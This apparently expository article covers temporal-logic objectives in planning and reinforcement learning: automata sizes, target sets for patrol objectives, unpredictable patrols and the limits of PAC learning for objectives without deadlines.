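Weinhuber and colleagues point out that the agent could even choose at random. Suppose it tosses a fair coin at every choice, including whether to keep an existing countdown. For n = 10, it records any given match with a probability of at least 1 in 2,048. To do so, it must be free when the flash comes, start counting, and then keep the countdown through nine more tosses. This low probability is enough when there are infinitely many matches and no deadline.

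The saving depends on the agent being able to try again without limit. If the objective is instead that the *first* ring comes exactly n steps after a flash, the agent has only one chance. Schewe and Tang prove that any automaton that is good for MDPs then needs at least 2ⁿ states, while one whose choices can depend on the future needs only n + 2.

It also depends on the world not reacting to the agent's guesses. An opponent who knew which flash the agent was counting from could ring the bell only for the others, so the pattern would occur forever without the automaton ever recording it. Automata that are safe against such opponents are called *good for games*, and for objectives like this one they save much less. They need at least on the order of the square root of the number of states a deterministic automaton needs, which still grows exponentially with n.

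The extra choices may also be harder for an agent that learns by trial and error than for a planner with a full model, which can work backwards from success to see which choice leads there. Hahn and colleagues note that the automata commonly used for this purpose have one irrevocable jump, often with a very large number of options. Their slim construction, which Weinhuber and colleagues used in their comparison, never has more than two options at a time. Hahn and colleagues also favour automata that let the agent correct an earlier mistake. The eleven-state automaton has both properties.

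### How far the saving extends

For LTL as a whole, building an automaton that is good for MDPs can still take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula (2 to the power of an exponential), even when the agent is allowed to choose. Hahn and colleagues show that no method can avoid this in the worst case, because a faster construction would give a faster way to plan for LTL objectives in MDPs, which the known lower bound for that problem rules out.

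The direct construction works for formulas of the form GFφ, where a finite stretch of the trajectory is always enough to show that φ holds. Weinhuber and colleagues prove that for these formulas the number of states is at most singly exponential in the length of φ, whereas existing constructions can produce a doubly exponential number. The lamp and bell example has only n + 1 states.

The direct construction saves little memory on another of their test objectives, which requires at least one of n on/off signals to keep changing forever. For nine signals, it produces an automaton with 19 states, compared with 20 for the reduced Owl automaton, but it is much faster, taking 0.23 seconds instead of about 38. The choice of translator can matter a great deal here, since the slim construction gives 513 states for eight signals before any reduction and Owl gives 33.

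### A short description of many states

A large number of states doesn't have to mean a long description. The deterministic memory for the lamp with n = 10 fits into ten yes/no variables, m₁ to m₁₀. At each step, m₁ takes the value "the lamp is flashing now" and every other variable takes the previous value of its neighbour:

> m₁ ← a, m₂ ← m₁, …, m₁₀ ← m₉

The automaton records a success if the bell rings while the old value of m₁₀ is "yes". Ten variables and ten update rules describe all 1,024 memory states. In general, k yes/no variables can describe up to 2ᵏ states. Here every combination can occur because the lamp can flash in any pattern.

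This distinction matters for results that seem to show that temporal goals require little computation. Many planning programs accept only goals about the final state, so researchers often translate a temporal goal into extra variables and a condition on the final state. Earlier general translations could grow exponentially with the size of the formula. *Polynomial-Time Reformulations of LTL Temporally Extended Goals into Final-State Goals* (Torres and Baier, 2015) gives a translation for finite trajectories that takes only polynomial time.

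Their method uses an *alternating automaton*, which can be in several states at once and accepts only if all of them lead to acceptance. These states work like a list of open obligations. *Non-Deterministic Planning with Temporally Extended Goals* (Camacho, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2017) builds on this method and describes the translated problem, which has one yes/no variable for each possible obligation. The number of possible obligations grows only linearly with the length of the formula. After each ordinary action, the planner must carry out a series of bookkeeping actions that update the list.

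For example, the planner splits "α and β" into two obligations and chooses one side of "α or β". For "eventually α", it can take on α now or carry the obligation over to the next step. In the one-time version of the lamp and the bell, the planner can choose a flash and replace the original obligation with "ring in ten steps", which becomes "ring in nine steps" after the next action. The plan succeeds if it ends with every obligation met.

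A translation that takes polynomial time can still leave a planner with an exponential number of states to search. If the formula produces k possible obligations, there are up to 2ᵏ different lists of them, and the bookkeeping actions also make plans longer. Torres and Baier avoid writing all these states down in advance. In their experiments, the method had strengths and weaknesses, and it appeared to clearly outperform the best existing methods on some classes of formulas.

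Letting the planner choose obligations is harmless when each action's outcome is predictable, but can cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the goal is "p at the next step or q at the next step", and the only action makes one of the two true at random. The action always achieves the goal, but the planner has to choose an obligation before the outcome is known, so it chooses the wrong one half the time. Camacho and colleagues find that their linear-size translations for uncertain outcomes are incomplete, meaning they can miss plans that exist. Their other translations can grow exponentially in theory, but they didn't in practice, and they performed better.

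### Goals about the past

Some objectives are easier to state in terms of the past. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) studies goals written as formulas about the past, like those that Bacchus and colleagues used for the coffee-delivery robot. One example goal requires that a passenger must always have paid the fare before getting on the bus.

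Like the earlier method, their translation stores the truth of certain parts of the formula. The key rule is that "φ since ψ" is true now in either of two cases:

1. ψ is true now.
2. φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true one step ago.

The planner therefore needs to store only one bit, the previous value of "φ since ψ", however long the history is. Doing this for every relevant part of the formula gives a translation of polynomial size that works for both certain and uncertain outcomes.

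In this form, the pattern of the lamp and the bell is "the bell is ringing now, and the lamp flashed n steps ago". The bits to store are "the lamp flashed one step ago", "the lamp flashed two steps ago" and so on, which are the variables m₁ to mₙ. For the one-time objective, one more bit records whether the pattern has ever occurred. The description again has about n variables and the automaton about 2ⁿ states.

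For other goals, using a formula about the past instead of the future can make the deterministic automaton exponentially smaller. The automaton for a past formula is at most singly exponential in the length of the formula, while the automaton for a future formula on finite trajectories can be doubly exponential. This is because a program can evaluate a past formula on the history it already has, but must consider all possible continuations for a future formula.

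Both kinds of formula can express the same objectives, but the best known algorithms for converting one kind into the other can take triply exponential time. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore recommend past formulas for goals that people would naturally state in the past tense, rather than rewriting every goal that way.

Past formulas can also express objectives over infinite trajectories. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (De Giacomo, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a formula to the finite prefixes of an infinite trajectory and requires it to hold for at least one prefix, all of them, infinitely many, or all but finitely many. The lamp and the bell are a case of "infinitely many". The paper then builds an automaton that is good for MDPs from the small automaton for the finite formula.

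### What uncertain outcomes cost

Whether a goal concerns the past or the future affects how hard planning is in the worst case. The table measures this difficulty using standard classes of problems. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, EXPTIME those it can solve in exponential time, and 2EXPTIME those it can solve in doubly exponential time. "Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. With uncertain outcomes, a plan has to succeed whichever outcomes occur, and the last two columns separate the effect of the world's description from that of the goal.

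| Goal | Certain outcomes | Uncertain outcomes: world | Uncertain outcomes: goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target set | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |
| Formula about the past | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Formula about the future | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

When each action has only one possible outcome, planning for a temporal goal is no harder in the worst case than planning to reach an ordinary target set. The planner only has to find one sequence of actions, and it can search for one without keeping all the augmented states in memory. If outcomes are uncertain, it has to choose an action for every situation that may arise.

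De Giacomo and Rubin (2018) prove the results for future formulas in *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals*. They also show that even the smallest successful plan may need a memory doubly exponential in the size of the goal. A better translation can't remove this memory requirement, because the memory is part of the plan itself. The same holds if the world is fair, meaning that every possible outcome of an action eventually occurs if the agent keeps trying that action in the same state.

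A planner that must succeed under every possible outcome can't simply use a nondeterministic automaton, which leaves some changes of memory open. If the agent chooses among these changes, its plan may rely on knowledge of the future. If the environment chooses, it can prevent the memory from recording success even after the agent has achieved the goal. This kind of planning therefore generally requires a deterministic automaton, whereas maximising a probability in an MDP does not.

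### Running totals and visited sites

Some objectives need a number in memory. Suppose an agent may spend at most B whole coins on its way to a target. The memory holds the amount left, from 0 to B, and the run fails if the agent spends more than it has. This multiplies the number of states by B + 1. With 1,000 world states and a limit of 100 coins, there are 101,000 pairs of world state and amount left.

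Storing any whole number up to 100 takes seven yes/no variables, and storing any up to a million takes twenty. Raising the limit from 100 to a million adds 13 variables to the description but multiplies the number of states by almost 10,000.

Other objectives require the memory to store a set. If a robot has to visit all n sites in any order, for example, the memory has to record which ones it has visited, and there are 2ⁿ possible sets. By the rule for the smallest memory, it has to distinguish all of them. If two histories led to different sets, some site is in only one of the sets, and a continuation that visits every site except that one completes the task in only one of the two cases. Ten sites multiply the number of states by up to 1,024, and twenty by up to 1,048,576. The actual number is slightly smaller because a robot standing at a site has already visited it, which rules out some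 combinations of position and set.

A fixed order makes the task much easier to track. If the robot has to visit n sites in a given order, the memory only has to record how many it has visited, which takes n + 1 states.

Letting the agent make choices about the memory, which reduced 1,024 states to 11 for the lamp and the bell, doesn't help with visits in any order. Even an automaton that could choose with full knowledge of the future would need 2ⁿ states, because each set of visited sites needs its own. Suppose successful runs passed through the same memory state after visits to two different sets of sites, S and T. The automaton would then also accept S followed by all the sites outside T, and T followed by all the sites outside S. At least one of these tours leaves out a site.

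Sums of rewards can be much cheaper to track than the histories behind them. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but the value of play halves with each day of delay, while the value of work falls by only 10%. Seen from day 0, the choice on day t is therefore between

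> 0.5 × 0.5ᵗ for play and 0.3 × 0.9ᵗ for work.

Play is worth more than work on day 0 (0.5 against 0.3), but work is worth more on day 1 (0.27 against 0.25), and its relative lead keeps growing after that. The best plan is to play once and then work forever, which is worth 3.2 in total, compared with 3 for working from the start and 1 for playing forever.

The world in this example has a single state, so nothing in it shows that a day has passed. A person who redoes the calculation each morning always finds it best to play today and start work tomorrow, so they play forever, which is the worst of these plans. Pitis proves that the problem is general. Under standard axioms of rational choice, rewards that depend only on the present state and action can't always combine objectives that discount the future at different rates.

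Storing the whole history would solve this, but for histories of length H the number of states could grow like (|S| + |A|)ᴴ, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of world states and actions. Pitis shows that it is enough to store one weight per objective, which the agent multiplies at every step by that objective's discount factor divided by a common one. With 0.9 as the common factor, the weight of work stays at 1 and the weight of play after t days is (5/9)ᵗ.

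This weight takes a new value every day, so the augmented state space is infinite even though each state's description has grown by only two numbers. But to act on it, the person only has to remember whether the first day is over, which takes a single bit.

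## Patrolling two rooms forever: objectives that no finite history completes

A guard robot that has to visit rooms A and B infinitely often never finishes its task, unlike a delivery robot, which is done when the coffee arrives. In LTL, the guard's objective is GF A ∧ GF B, where A and B mean that the robot is in that room. The proof that every objective becomes a target set assumed finite trajectories. Without that assumption, the result fails for the patrol, because no finite history completes it.

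Even when the state is the full history, no target set captures the patrolling objective. Suppose there were a set G of histories that a trajectory enters exactly when it satisfies the objective. A robot that alternates between the rooms forever satisfies it, so at some step its history h is in G. A second robot could copy the first up to that step and then stay in room A forever. Its trajectory also enters G at h, but it fails the objective because it never visits room B again, which contradicts the definition of G. No other memory would help, because the full history already contains everything a memory could record.

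No finite history establishes failure either. However long a robot has stayed in room A, it can still start patrolling and visit both rooms infinitely often. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, call such objectives *fairness* specifications. Under these specifications, adding or deleting a finite stretch at the start of a successful trajectory leaves it successful. For "visit A at least once", adding a stretch also preserves success, but deleting one may not, since the deleted stretch may contain the only visit.

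### When a verdict is possible

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) use Manna and Pnueli's 1987 classification to determine which objectives an agent can learn with guarantees. Most of the classes are defined by comparing the beginnings of a trajectory with a set L of finite histories.

| Class | The trajectory succeeds if | Example | Can a history prove success? | Can a history prove failure? |
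|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | its first H steps are of the right kind | be in A for the first two steps | yes, by step H | yes, by step H |
| Guarantee | at least one beginning is in L | visit A eventually | yes | not in general |
| Safety | every beginning is in L | never enter the storeroom | not in general | yes |
| Recurrence | infinitely many beginnings are in L | visit A infinitely often | not in general | not in general |
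| Persistence | all but finitely many beginnings are in L | eventually stay in A for good | not in general | not in general |

Logical combinations of guarantee and safety objectives, such as "visit A at some point and never enter the storeroom", form the class called *obligation*. Combinations of recurrence and persistence objectives form the broadest class, *reactivity*. The patrol is a recurrence objective, and its set L contains the histories in which the robot has just completed a round, meaning a visit to A and then one to B.

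Target sets fit only objectives whose success is always certain by some finite time. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) points out that reachability corresponds to the *open* sets of trajectories. A set of trajectories is open if each trajectory in it has a finite beginning and every possible continuation of that beginning is also in the set.

Suppose success means entering a target set of histories. If a trajectory enters the set at h, every continuation of h succeeds too, so the successful trajectories form an open set. Conversely, if the successful trajectories form an open set, the target set can consist of all histories whose continuations all succeed. Every successful trajectory enters this set at some point, and no unsuccessful one does.

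"Never enter the storeroom" therefore has no target set in general, but its failures form a set that a planner can try to avoid. Adding a deadline makes a target set possible but changes the objective. For example, "Visit each room four times before six in the morning" is finitary, and a robot that has made those visits can switch off at six.

### Building a target set for the patrol

The standard repair gives up on finding histories that prove success. Its target set contains the states from which the robot can keep succeeding.

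A robot moves around a building with a hall, rooms A and B, and a storeroom. It starts in the hall. A door connects A and B, and the robot can return to the hall from either room. From the hall it can head only for A, and one time in ten it enters the storeroom by mistake. The storeroom's only door leads back to the hall. At any step, the robot can also stay where it is.

The repair has four steps:

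1. *Form the product.* The automaton has two memory states, "A due" and "B due", and starts in "A due". Entering A when A is due changes the memory to "B due". Entering B when B is due changes it back and completes a round. This second change is the *accepting transition*, and the patrol succeeds if it occurs infinitely often. There are eight pairs of place and memory state, of which six can occur, because A is never due while the robot is in A, and likewise for B.
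2. *Find the end components.* An *end component* is a set of states together with some permitted actions in each. The permitted actions never lead out of the set, and by using them the robot can get from any state in it to any other.
3. *Mark the end components that contain an accepting transition.*
4. *Make the states in all the marked components the target set.*

The last step has to include every marked component. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot on a two-by-two grid that may settle permanently in either of the two cells next to its start but must never enter the fourth. Each move takes it along the row or the column at random. If both directions are equally likely, a robot that moves once and then rests always succeeds, while one that keeps moving until it reaches one particular cell succeeds with probability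 at most 2/3.

The justification is a theorem that Weinhuber and colleagues take from Luca de Alfaro's work in the 1990s. Once the robot is in an end component, some strategy keeps it there forever and, with probability 1, has it take every permitted action in each of the component's states. Under any strategy, the robot reaches some end component with probability 1.

To see why the repair works, first suppose the robot is in a marked component and chooses permitted actions at random. As with the lamp and the bell, it has unlimited attempts, each with at least some fixed positive chance of success, so it completes infinitely many rounds with probability 1.

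The other direction uses the states and actions that occur infinitely often in a run. If the robot takes an action infinitely often, then with probability 1 every possible outcome of that action also occurs infinitely often. These actions therefore never lead out of this set of states, and the run keeps travelling between the states, so the states and actions form an end component. If the run completes infinitely many rounds, that component contains an accepting transition. The highest probability of an endless patrol therefore equals the highest probability of reaching the target set.

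### The same patrol in a building with a locking door

Now suppose the storeroom door locks behind the robot. The rooms, the automaton and the objective stay the same. The table shows which pairs belong to the target set in each building and, for the building with the locking door, the best chance of an endless patrol from each pair.

| Pair | Ordinary door | Locking door | Best chance with locking door |
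|---|---|---|---|
| (hall, A due) | in the set | outside | 90% |
| (hall, B due) | in the set | outside | 90% |
| (A, B due) | in the set | in the set | 100% |
| (B, A due) | in the set | in the set | 100% |
| (storeroom, A due) | in the set | outside | 0% |
| (storeroom, B due) | in the set | outside | 0% |

With an ordinary door, all six pairs form one accepting end component, because the robot can always return from the storeroom and try again. If the door locks, the only accepting end component consists of A and B. The hall can't belong to it because the only action that leads from the hall to A may instead lead to the storeroom.

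The guard robot's target set thus depends on the world's dynamics as well as on the objective, so a designer has to inspect the doors before writing it down. By contrast, the coffee robot's target set was always the pairs with the memory state "done", wherever the corridor's walls stood.

Any risk of mistaking the doors, however small, has the same effect on the target set. In the building with the locking door, the set would still have two pairs if the robot mistook the doors once in a million attempts. If it never mistook them, both hall pairs would join the set.

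Even for a fixed building, more than one target set works. Palasamudram and colleagues describe a version for *omega-regular* objectives, a family that includes everything LTL can express. Their set contains every state from which the agent can succeed with probability 1, and which states qualify depends only on which transitions are possible. The best chance of success equals the best chance of reaching this set. Suppose the robot started on a porch with a one-way door into room A. The porch would be in this set but in no marked component, because a robot that stays there completes no rounds and one that leaves can never return.

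Palasamudram and colleagues conclude that reachability is the core task for all omega-regular objectives. This is well supported as a claim about computation, since fast graph algorithms find the target set and exact probabilities matter only for the chance of reaching it. It is less convincing as an account of the robot's task. With an ordinary door, the guard robot starts in the target set, so all its patrolling happens after it has "reached the goal". If it stays in the hall forever, it never leaves the target set but still fails. Reaching the set means the robot *can* succeed from then on, but it still needs a strategy for doing so.

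The set also fits Flint's account of goal-like behaviour poorly. In the building with an ordinary door, the target set contains every state that can occur, so there is no larger region from which the system could move towards it. The robot's behaviour has some of the robustness Flint describes, since it will resume its rounds if someone carries it to the storeroom. But this robustness comes from its strategy, and the target set would be the same for a robot that stays wherever someone puts it.

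"Infinitely often" is also weaker than what most people want from a guard. A robot could rest for an hour after its first round and double the rest after each later round. It would satisfy the objective, even though its thirty-first rest would last about 122,000 years. Kazemi and colleagues show that rewards can encourage this. In their example, an agent earns 1 for each step it stays in one state but has to visit another infinitely often. If it stays for k steps between visits, it averages k/(k + 2) per step, which is 0.99 for k = 198. It can average 1 and still satisfy the objective only if k grows without limit.

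### Ending the patrol by lottery

The end components depend on which transitions are possible, so an agent that doesn't have this information can't compute them. Hahn and colleagues get around this by adding an artificial goal state, which the agent moves to with a small probability 1 − ζ after each accepting transition. An agent that would otherwise complete infinitely many rounds reaches this state with probability 1, so the objective becomes to reach a single state.

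However, an agent that eventually stops can also reach the artificial goal. With ζ = 0.99, a robot that completes 100 rounds and then breaks down has a 63% chance of reaching it. A robot that patrols forever with probability 1/2, and otherwise never completes a round, has a 50% chance. Maximising this chance therefore selects the first robot, even though it never patrols forever. With ζ = 0.9999, the first robot's chance falls to about 1%, and the second robot correctly ranks higher.

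Hahn and colleagues prove that every finite world has a threshold for ζ above which any strategy that maximises the chance of winning the lottery also maximises the chance of satisfying the objective. The threshold depends on the world, so this version of the target also depends on the dynamics. If some strategy satisfies the objective with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works.

Another option is to reward the robot for each round instead of using a target set. Maximising the average reward per step can fail, because the average measures how often rounds occur. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that guarantees an accepting transition every ten steps with one that either produces one at every step or fails, each with probability 1/2. The expected averages are 0.1 and 0.5, so maximising the average selects the less reliable policy.

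Kazemi and colleagues avoid this conflict by restricting the worlds and the objectives. They assume that the agent can get from any state of the world to any other, and that adding a beginning to a successful trajectory never makes it fail. The best chance of success is then either 0 or 1. These assumptions cover the building with the ordinary door but not the one with the locking door, because there a robot in the storeroom can never return to A.

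Even in worlds of this kind, the automaton can introduce a trap of its own. If the objective is "eventually stay in A for good or eventually stay out of A for good", the memory may enter a state for one option from which the other is unreachable. Kazemi and colleagues therefore let the agent reset its memory at a penalty. The penalty must be large enough that the agent gains nothing by resetting forever, and the required size again depends on the world.

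### A patrol that a thief can't predict

A guard that alternates strictly between A and B satisfies the objective, but a thief who watches it for a few minutes will know when each room will be empty. Chen, Li and Yin (2022) point out in *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* that deterministic policies are enough to complete LTL tasks. If every action also has only one possible outcome, such a policy always produces the same trajectory.

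Suppose the guard robot should also be unpredictable. No memory of a single run can turn this requirement into a target set, because a robot following a fixed script could take any route that an unpredictable robot takes. Both robots would then have the same history and the same memory, so either both succeed or both fail. If some route enters the target set, a robot scripted to follow it is certain to succeed despite being perfectly predictable, and if no route enters the set, no robot can succeed.

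Rewards for whole histories can't favor unpredictability either. The usual measure of unpredictability is *entropy*, −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. A robot that always follows one route has an entropy of 0, and one that chooses between two routes with a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. But the second robot's expected reward is the average of the rewards for its two routes, so it can't exceed the reward for always taking the better one.

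The state could include the robot's own rule for making random choices, and the target set could be all states in which that rule is sufficiently random. Whether the robot was in this set would then be settled before its first step, regardless of what it did afterwards.

*Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) defines the entropy of a patrol over all the paths that a policy can produce. Other objectives concern how evenly the robot spreads its visits. Memory is useful for some of these, as in the case of a guard that makes two visits each night. The table gives the entropy in bits.

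| Patrol | Rooms visited, over many nights | Rooms visited, average within a night | Routes, over many nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for each visit | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Always visit A, then B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for the first visit, then visit the other room | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three patrols visit the two rooms equally often in the long run, but the coin-tossing robot visits the same room twice on half of its nights. A robot that remembers its first visit can avoid this and still randomise the order.

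*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* analyses the difference between the first two measures. If only the average over many runs counts, memory doesn't help. A policy without memory can choose each action in state s at time t with the same probability as the history-dependent policy does, averaged over the histories that lead there. Both policies then have the same probability of being in each state at each time.

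Adding memory to the state can help when the objective concerns a single run. The spread of visits in one run is a property of its history, so we can reward that spread at the end if the state includes the full history. For two visits per night, the target set is the histories in which the robot has visited both rooms. In general, the best policy for this objective needs no randomness, whereas a robot without memory may have to choose rooms at random because it can't tell which ones it has already visited.

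Finding the best policy is NP-hard. Sometimes the agent needs to remember much less than the full history. One of the paper's test worlds has a central state with one neighbour on each side and runs of nine steps, so there are up to 3⁹ = 19,683 histories, but the agent only has to remember which side it just came from and go to the other one. In another, any memory shorter than the whole run loses something.

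For an endless patrol, the total entropy of the routes is often infinite, so it can't be used to rank policies. A robot that switches rooms with probability 1/2 at each step and one that switches with probability 1/100 both have infinite total entropy. Chen and colleagues instead use the *entropy rate*, the long-run average per step, which is 1 bit for the first robot and about 0.08 bits for the second.

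Even when each policy's total entropy is finite, there may be no policy that maximises it. Savas and colleagues calculate the total by multiplying the entropy of the next move in each state by the expected number of visits to that state, and adding the results. Suppose a robot waits before its first round, leaves with probability p at each step, and then follows a fixed route. Its total entropy is 2 bits for p = 1/2, 4.7 bits for p = 1/10 and 8.1 bits for p = 1/100. The total keeps rising as p gets smaller, but at p = 0 the robot never leaves and the total is zero, so no value of p is best. In some worlds, policies that depend on the time can reach infinite total entropy even though no policy with a fixed rule for each state can.

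Chen and colleagues combine the entropy rate with the repair for endless objectives. Their algorithm uses the product and its end components to identify the policies that complete the task with probability 1, and searches for the most unpredictable one. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the model. In a building with only rooms A and B, it is optimal to toss a fair coin at each step to decide whether to stay or switch. This policy achieves the maximum entropy rate of 1 bit per step and visits both rooms infinitely often with probability 1. However, about once in every 512 departures from a room, the robot stays away for at least ten steps.

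## Learning to reach a state in an unknown world: what data can guarantee

A planner given the transition probabilities for the guard robot's building can calculate the robot's best chance of patrolling forever. A robot that has to learn how the doors behave can only estimate those probabilities from the moves it has seen. For an objective without a deadline, no fixed number of moves is enough to find a policy close to the best one in every world of a given size. This is true even if the target is an ordinary world state and the agent needs no memory.

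### Probably approximately correct

Yang and colleagues measure learning by a standard called *probably approximately correct* (PAC). The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent must learn a policy whose chance of success is within ε of the best possible. For example, if the best policy succeeds 95% of the time and ε and δ are both 0.1, training must have at least a 90% chance of producing a policy that succeeds at least 85% of the time.

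The agent must do this with a number of samples (observed transitions) that is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions. The same number has to work for every world of that size, so it can't depend on the transition probabilities.

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL objective has such a guarantee if and only if it is finitary, meaning that the first H steps always decide whether it is met, for some fixed number H. Objectives that are not finitary lack the guarantee even when the agent can test any action in any state without first travelling there.

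### Two worlds that look the same

The proof uses two worlds with the same three states, g, h and q. The agent starts in g and has two actions. In the first world, action 1 leads to h with probability p and action 2 leads to q with probability p. In the second world, the two actions are swapped. If an action has no effect, the agent stays in g. Once it reaches h or q, it can never get to the other. The objective is to reach h eventually.

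An agent that knows its world repeats the right action and reaches h with probability 1, however small p is. An agent that repeats the wrong action never reaches h. An agent that doesn't know which action is right has to observe at least one move out of g to find out, and N tries produce at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Tries | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
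| 100 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% |

If p is one in a million, the agent still has a 99% chance of having learned nothing after 10,000 tries. It also can't hedge, because whichever action finally takes it out of g leads to h in one world and to q in the other. Any policy's chances of success in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so for ε below 1/2, no policy is near-optimal in both.

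From this, Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of samples:

> N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1.6 million samples if p is one in a million and 1.6 billion if p is one in a billion. Both worlds have three states and two actions whatever the value of p, so a PAC guarantee would need a single number of samples that works for every p, and the bound rules this out.

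A deadline removes the problem. If the agent has to reach h within 100 steps and p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds only 0.01% of the time, so choosing the wrong action lowers the chance of success by at most that much. The choice changes the probability of success by more than 0.1 only if p is above about 0.001, and then 2,200 tries reveal the right action with 90% probability. The deadline requires a step counter in the state, so here adding memory makes the objective easier to learn.

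The same two worlds, with suitable labels, cover every other objective that isn't finitary. Such an objective always has either a success that the agent could still ruin at any time or a failure it could still repair at any time. For "never enter the storeroom", q is the storeroom. For the endless patrol, the agent alternates between rooms A and B until it leaves g and after it reaches h, but after it reaches q it stays in A forever. In both examples, the agent succeeds exactly when it reaches h.

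*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends the positive half of the theorem beyond LTL. An objective is continuous if a long enough beginning of a trajectory determines its value to any desired accuracy. Discounted reward has this property because late rewards contribute little to the total. "Eventually reach h" doesn't have it, because an agent that has spent a million steps in g may still succeed or fail completely.

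### Fifteen algorithms on the two worlds

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms depend on p in practice. They tested fifteen methods, combining five ways of turning an LTL objective into rewards with three standard learning algorithms. They used five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001, each about a third of the one before, and allowed between 10 and 100,000 samples. For each setting, they repeated training until they had a precise estimate of how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best.

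For each p, this frequency rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew, and smaller values of p required more samples to reach the same frequency. The fifteen methods gave similar results, as did a second test in which a robot had to cross a grid with traps.

Yang and colleagues' lower bound on the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/p, from about 15 at p = 0.1 to about 1,600 at p = 0.001. They describe this growth as exponential, but it is exponential only in the number of times they divided p by the same factor. The difficulty is that an agent that doesn't know p can't tell which curve it is on, so it doesn't know when to stop, not that rare events take an extreme number of samples to find.

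### A cost that comes from the missing deadline

In the two worlds, the target set contains only the world state h, there is no automaton or product, and the best policy repeats one action. State augmentation is therefore not the only possible reason an agent fails to learn a temporal objective. The coffee robot's task has no PAC guarantee in an unknown corridor, but neither does "get to the office", which needs no added memory. Part of the difficulty of learning comes from target sets without deadlines, and it would remain even if the added memory made learning no harder.

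Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC algorithm exists for safety or reachability objectives. Their result concerns each class as a whole, so it leaves open whether some objectives in the class are learnable. Yang and colleagues settle this for each LTL formula.

### What the agent would have to know

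Guarantees become possible again if the agent knows something about the world in advance. The simplest example is a lower limit on the nonzero transition probabilities. If the agent in g knows that p is at least one in a million, it can plan for 2.3 million tries, which will reveal the right action with 90% probability.

Another possibility is to know how long the world takes to show its recurring behaviour. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) defines the *ε-recurrence time*, roughly the time after which finite trajectories show the recurring behaviour of infinite ones with high probability. The number of samples the algorithm needs is polynomial in a set of parameters that includes this time. Palasamudram and colleagues also list guarantees based on the expected distance to the target.

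In the two worlds, all of these amount to knowing p. If p is one in a million, the agent takes a million steps on average to leave g, and needs about 2.3 million to have a 90% chance of leaving. An engineer may know such a figure for a machine with documented failure rates, but an agent can't get it from its own data.

Without this knowledge, the designer can weaken the guarantee or change the objective. Some algorithms stop after a set time and return a policy with the smallest ε they can prove, which may be 1, and then the bound guarantees nothing. Another approach gives every "eventually" a random deadline. If the deadline expires with probability 0.1 at each step, for example, the agent has ten steps on average, and a target that takes a million steps to reach adds very little to the objective.

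### Guessing the smallest probability

Palasamudram and colleagues give up the fixed number of samples and aim for a policy that is optimal in the long run. Their algorithm works in stages. In stage k, it assumes that no nonzero transition probability is below 1/2ᵏ, and it also sets both ε and δ to 1/2ᵏ. Each stage has four steps:

1. The agent runs many simulations and counts the transitions.
2. It lowers each estimated probability by a safety margin. After 10,000 tries of an action, the margin for 90% confidence is about 0.012.
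3. It calculates two bounds on the chance of success, one treating the probability lost to the margins as certain failure and the other as certain success. End components, the regions the agent could stay in forever, would keep these bounds apart, so the algorithm first merges each one into a single state.
4. It chooses the policy that looks best under the upper bound.

The guess matters when the agent seems to be stuck. Suppose p is one in a million and the agent has made 10,000 tries in g without leaving. In stage 10, it assumes that any exit has a probability of at least 1/1,024. Under that assumption, the chance of missing an exit in 10,000 tries is below 0.01%, so the agent wrongly concludes that g is a trap. By stage 20, the guess has fallen below p, to 1/1,048,576, and the agent makes at least 14.5 million tries before it concludes that g is a trap.

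From then on, each stage has a PAC guarantee. There are only finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, so there is a smallest gap between the best value and the next best. Once ε is below this gap, a policy within ε of optimal must be exactly optimal. The failure probabilities from stage 20 on add up to at most 1/2¹⁹, or about one in 524,000. Because the failure probabilities have a finite sum, with probability 1 the algorithm fails only finitely many times.

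This doesn't contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues, because the agent never learns that it has reached stage 20. Palasamudram and colleagues give a general lower bound on the gap, but it is extremely loose. For the two worlds with p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁸, while the true gap is 1.

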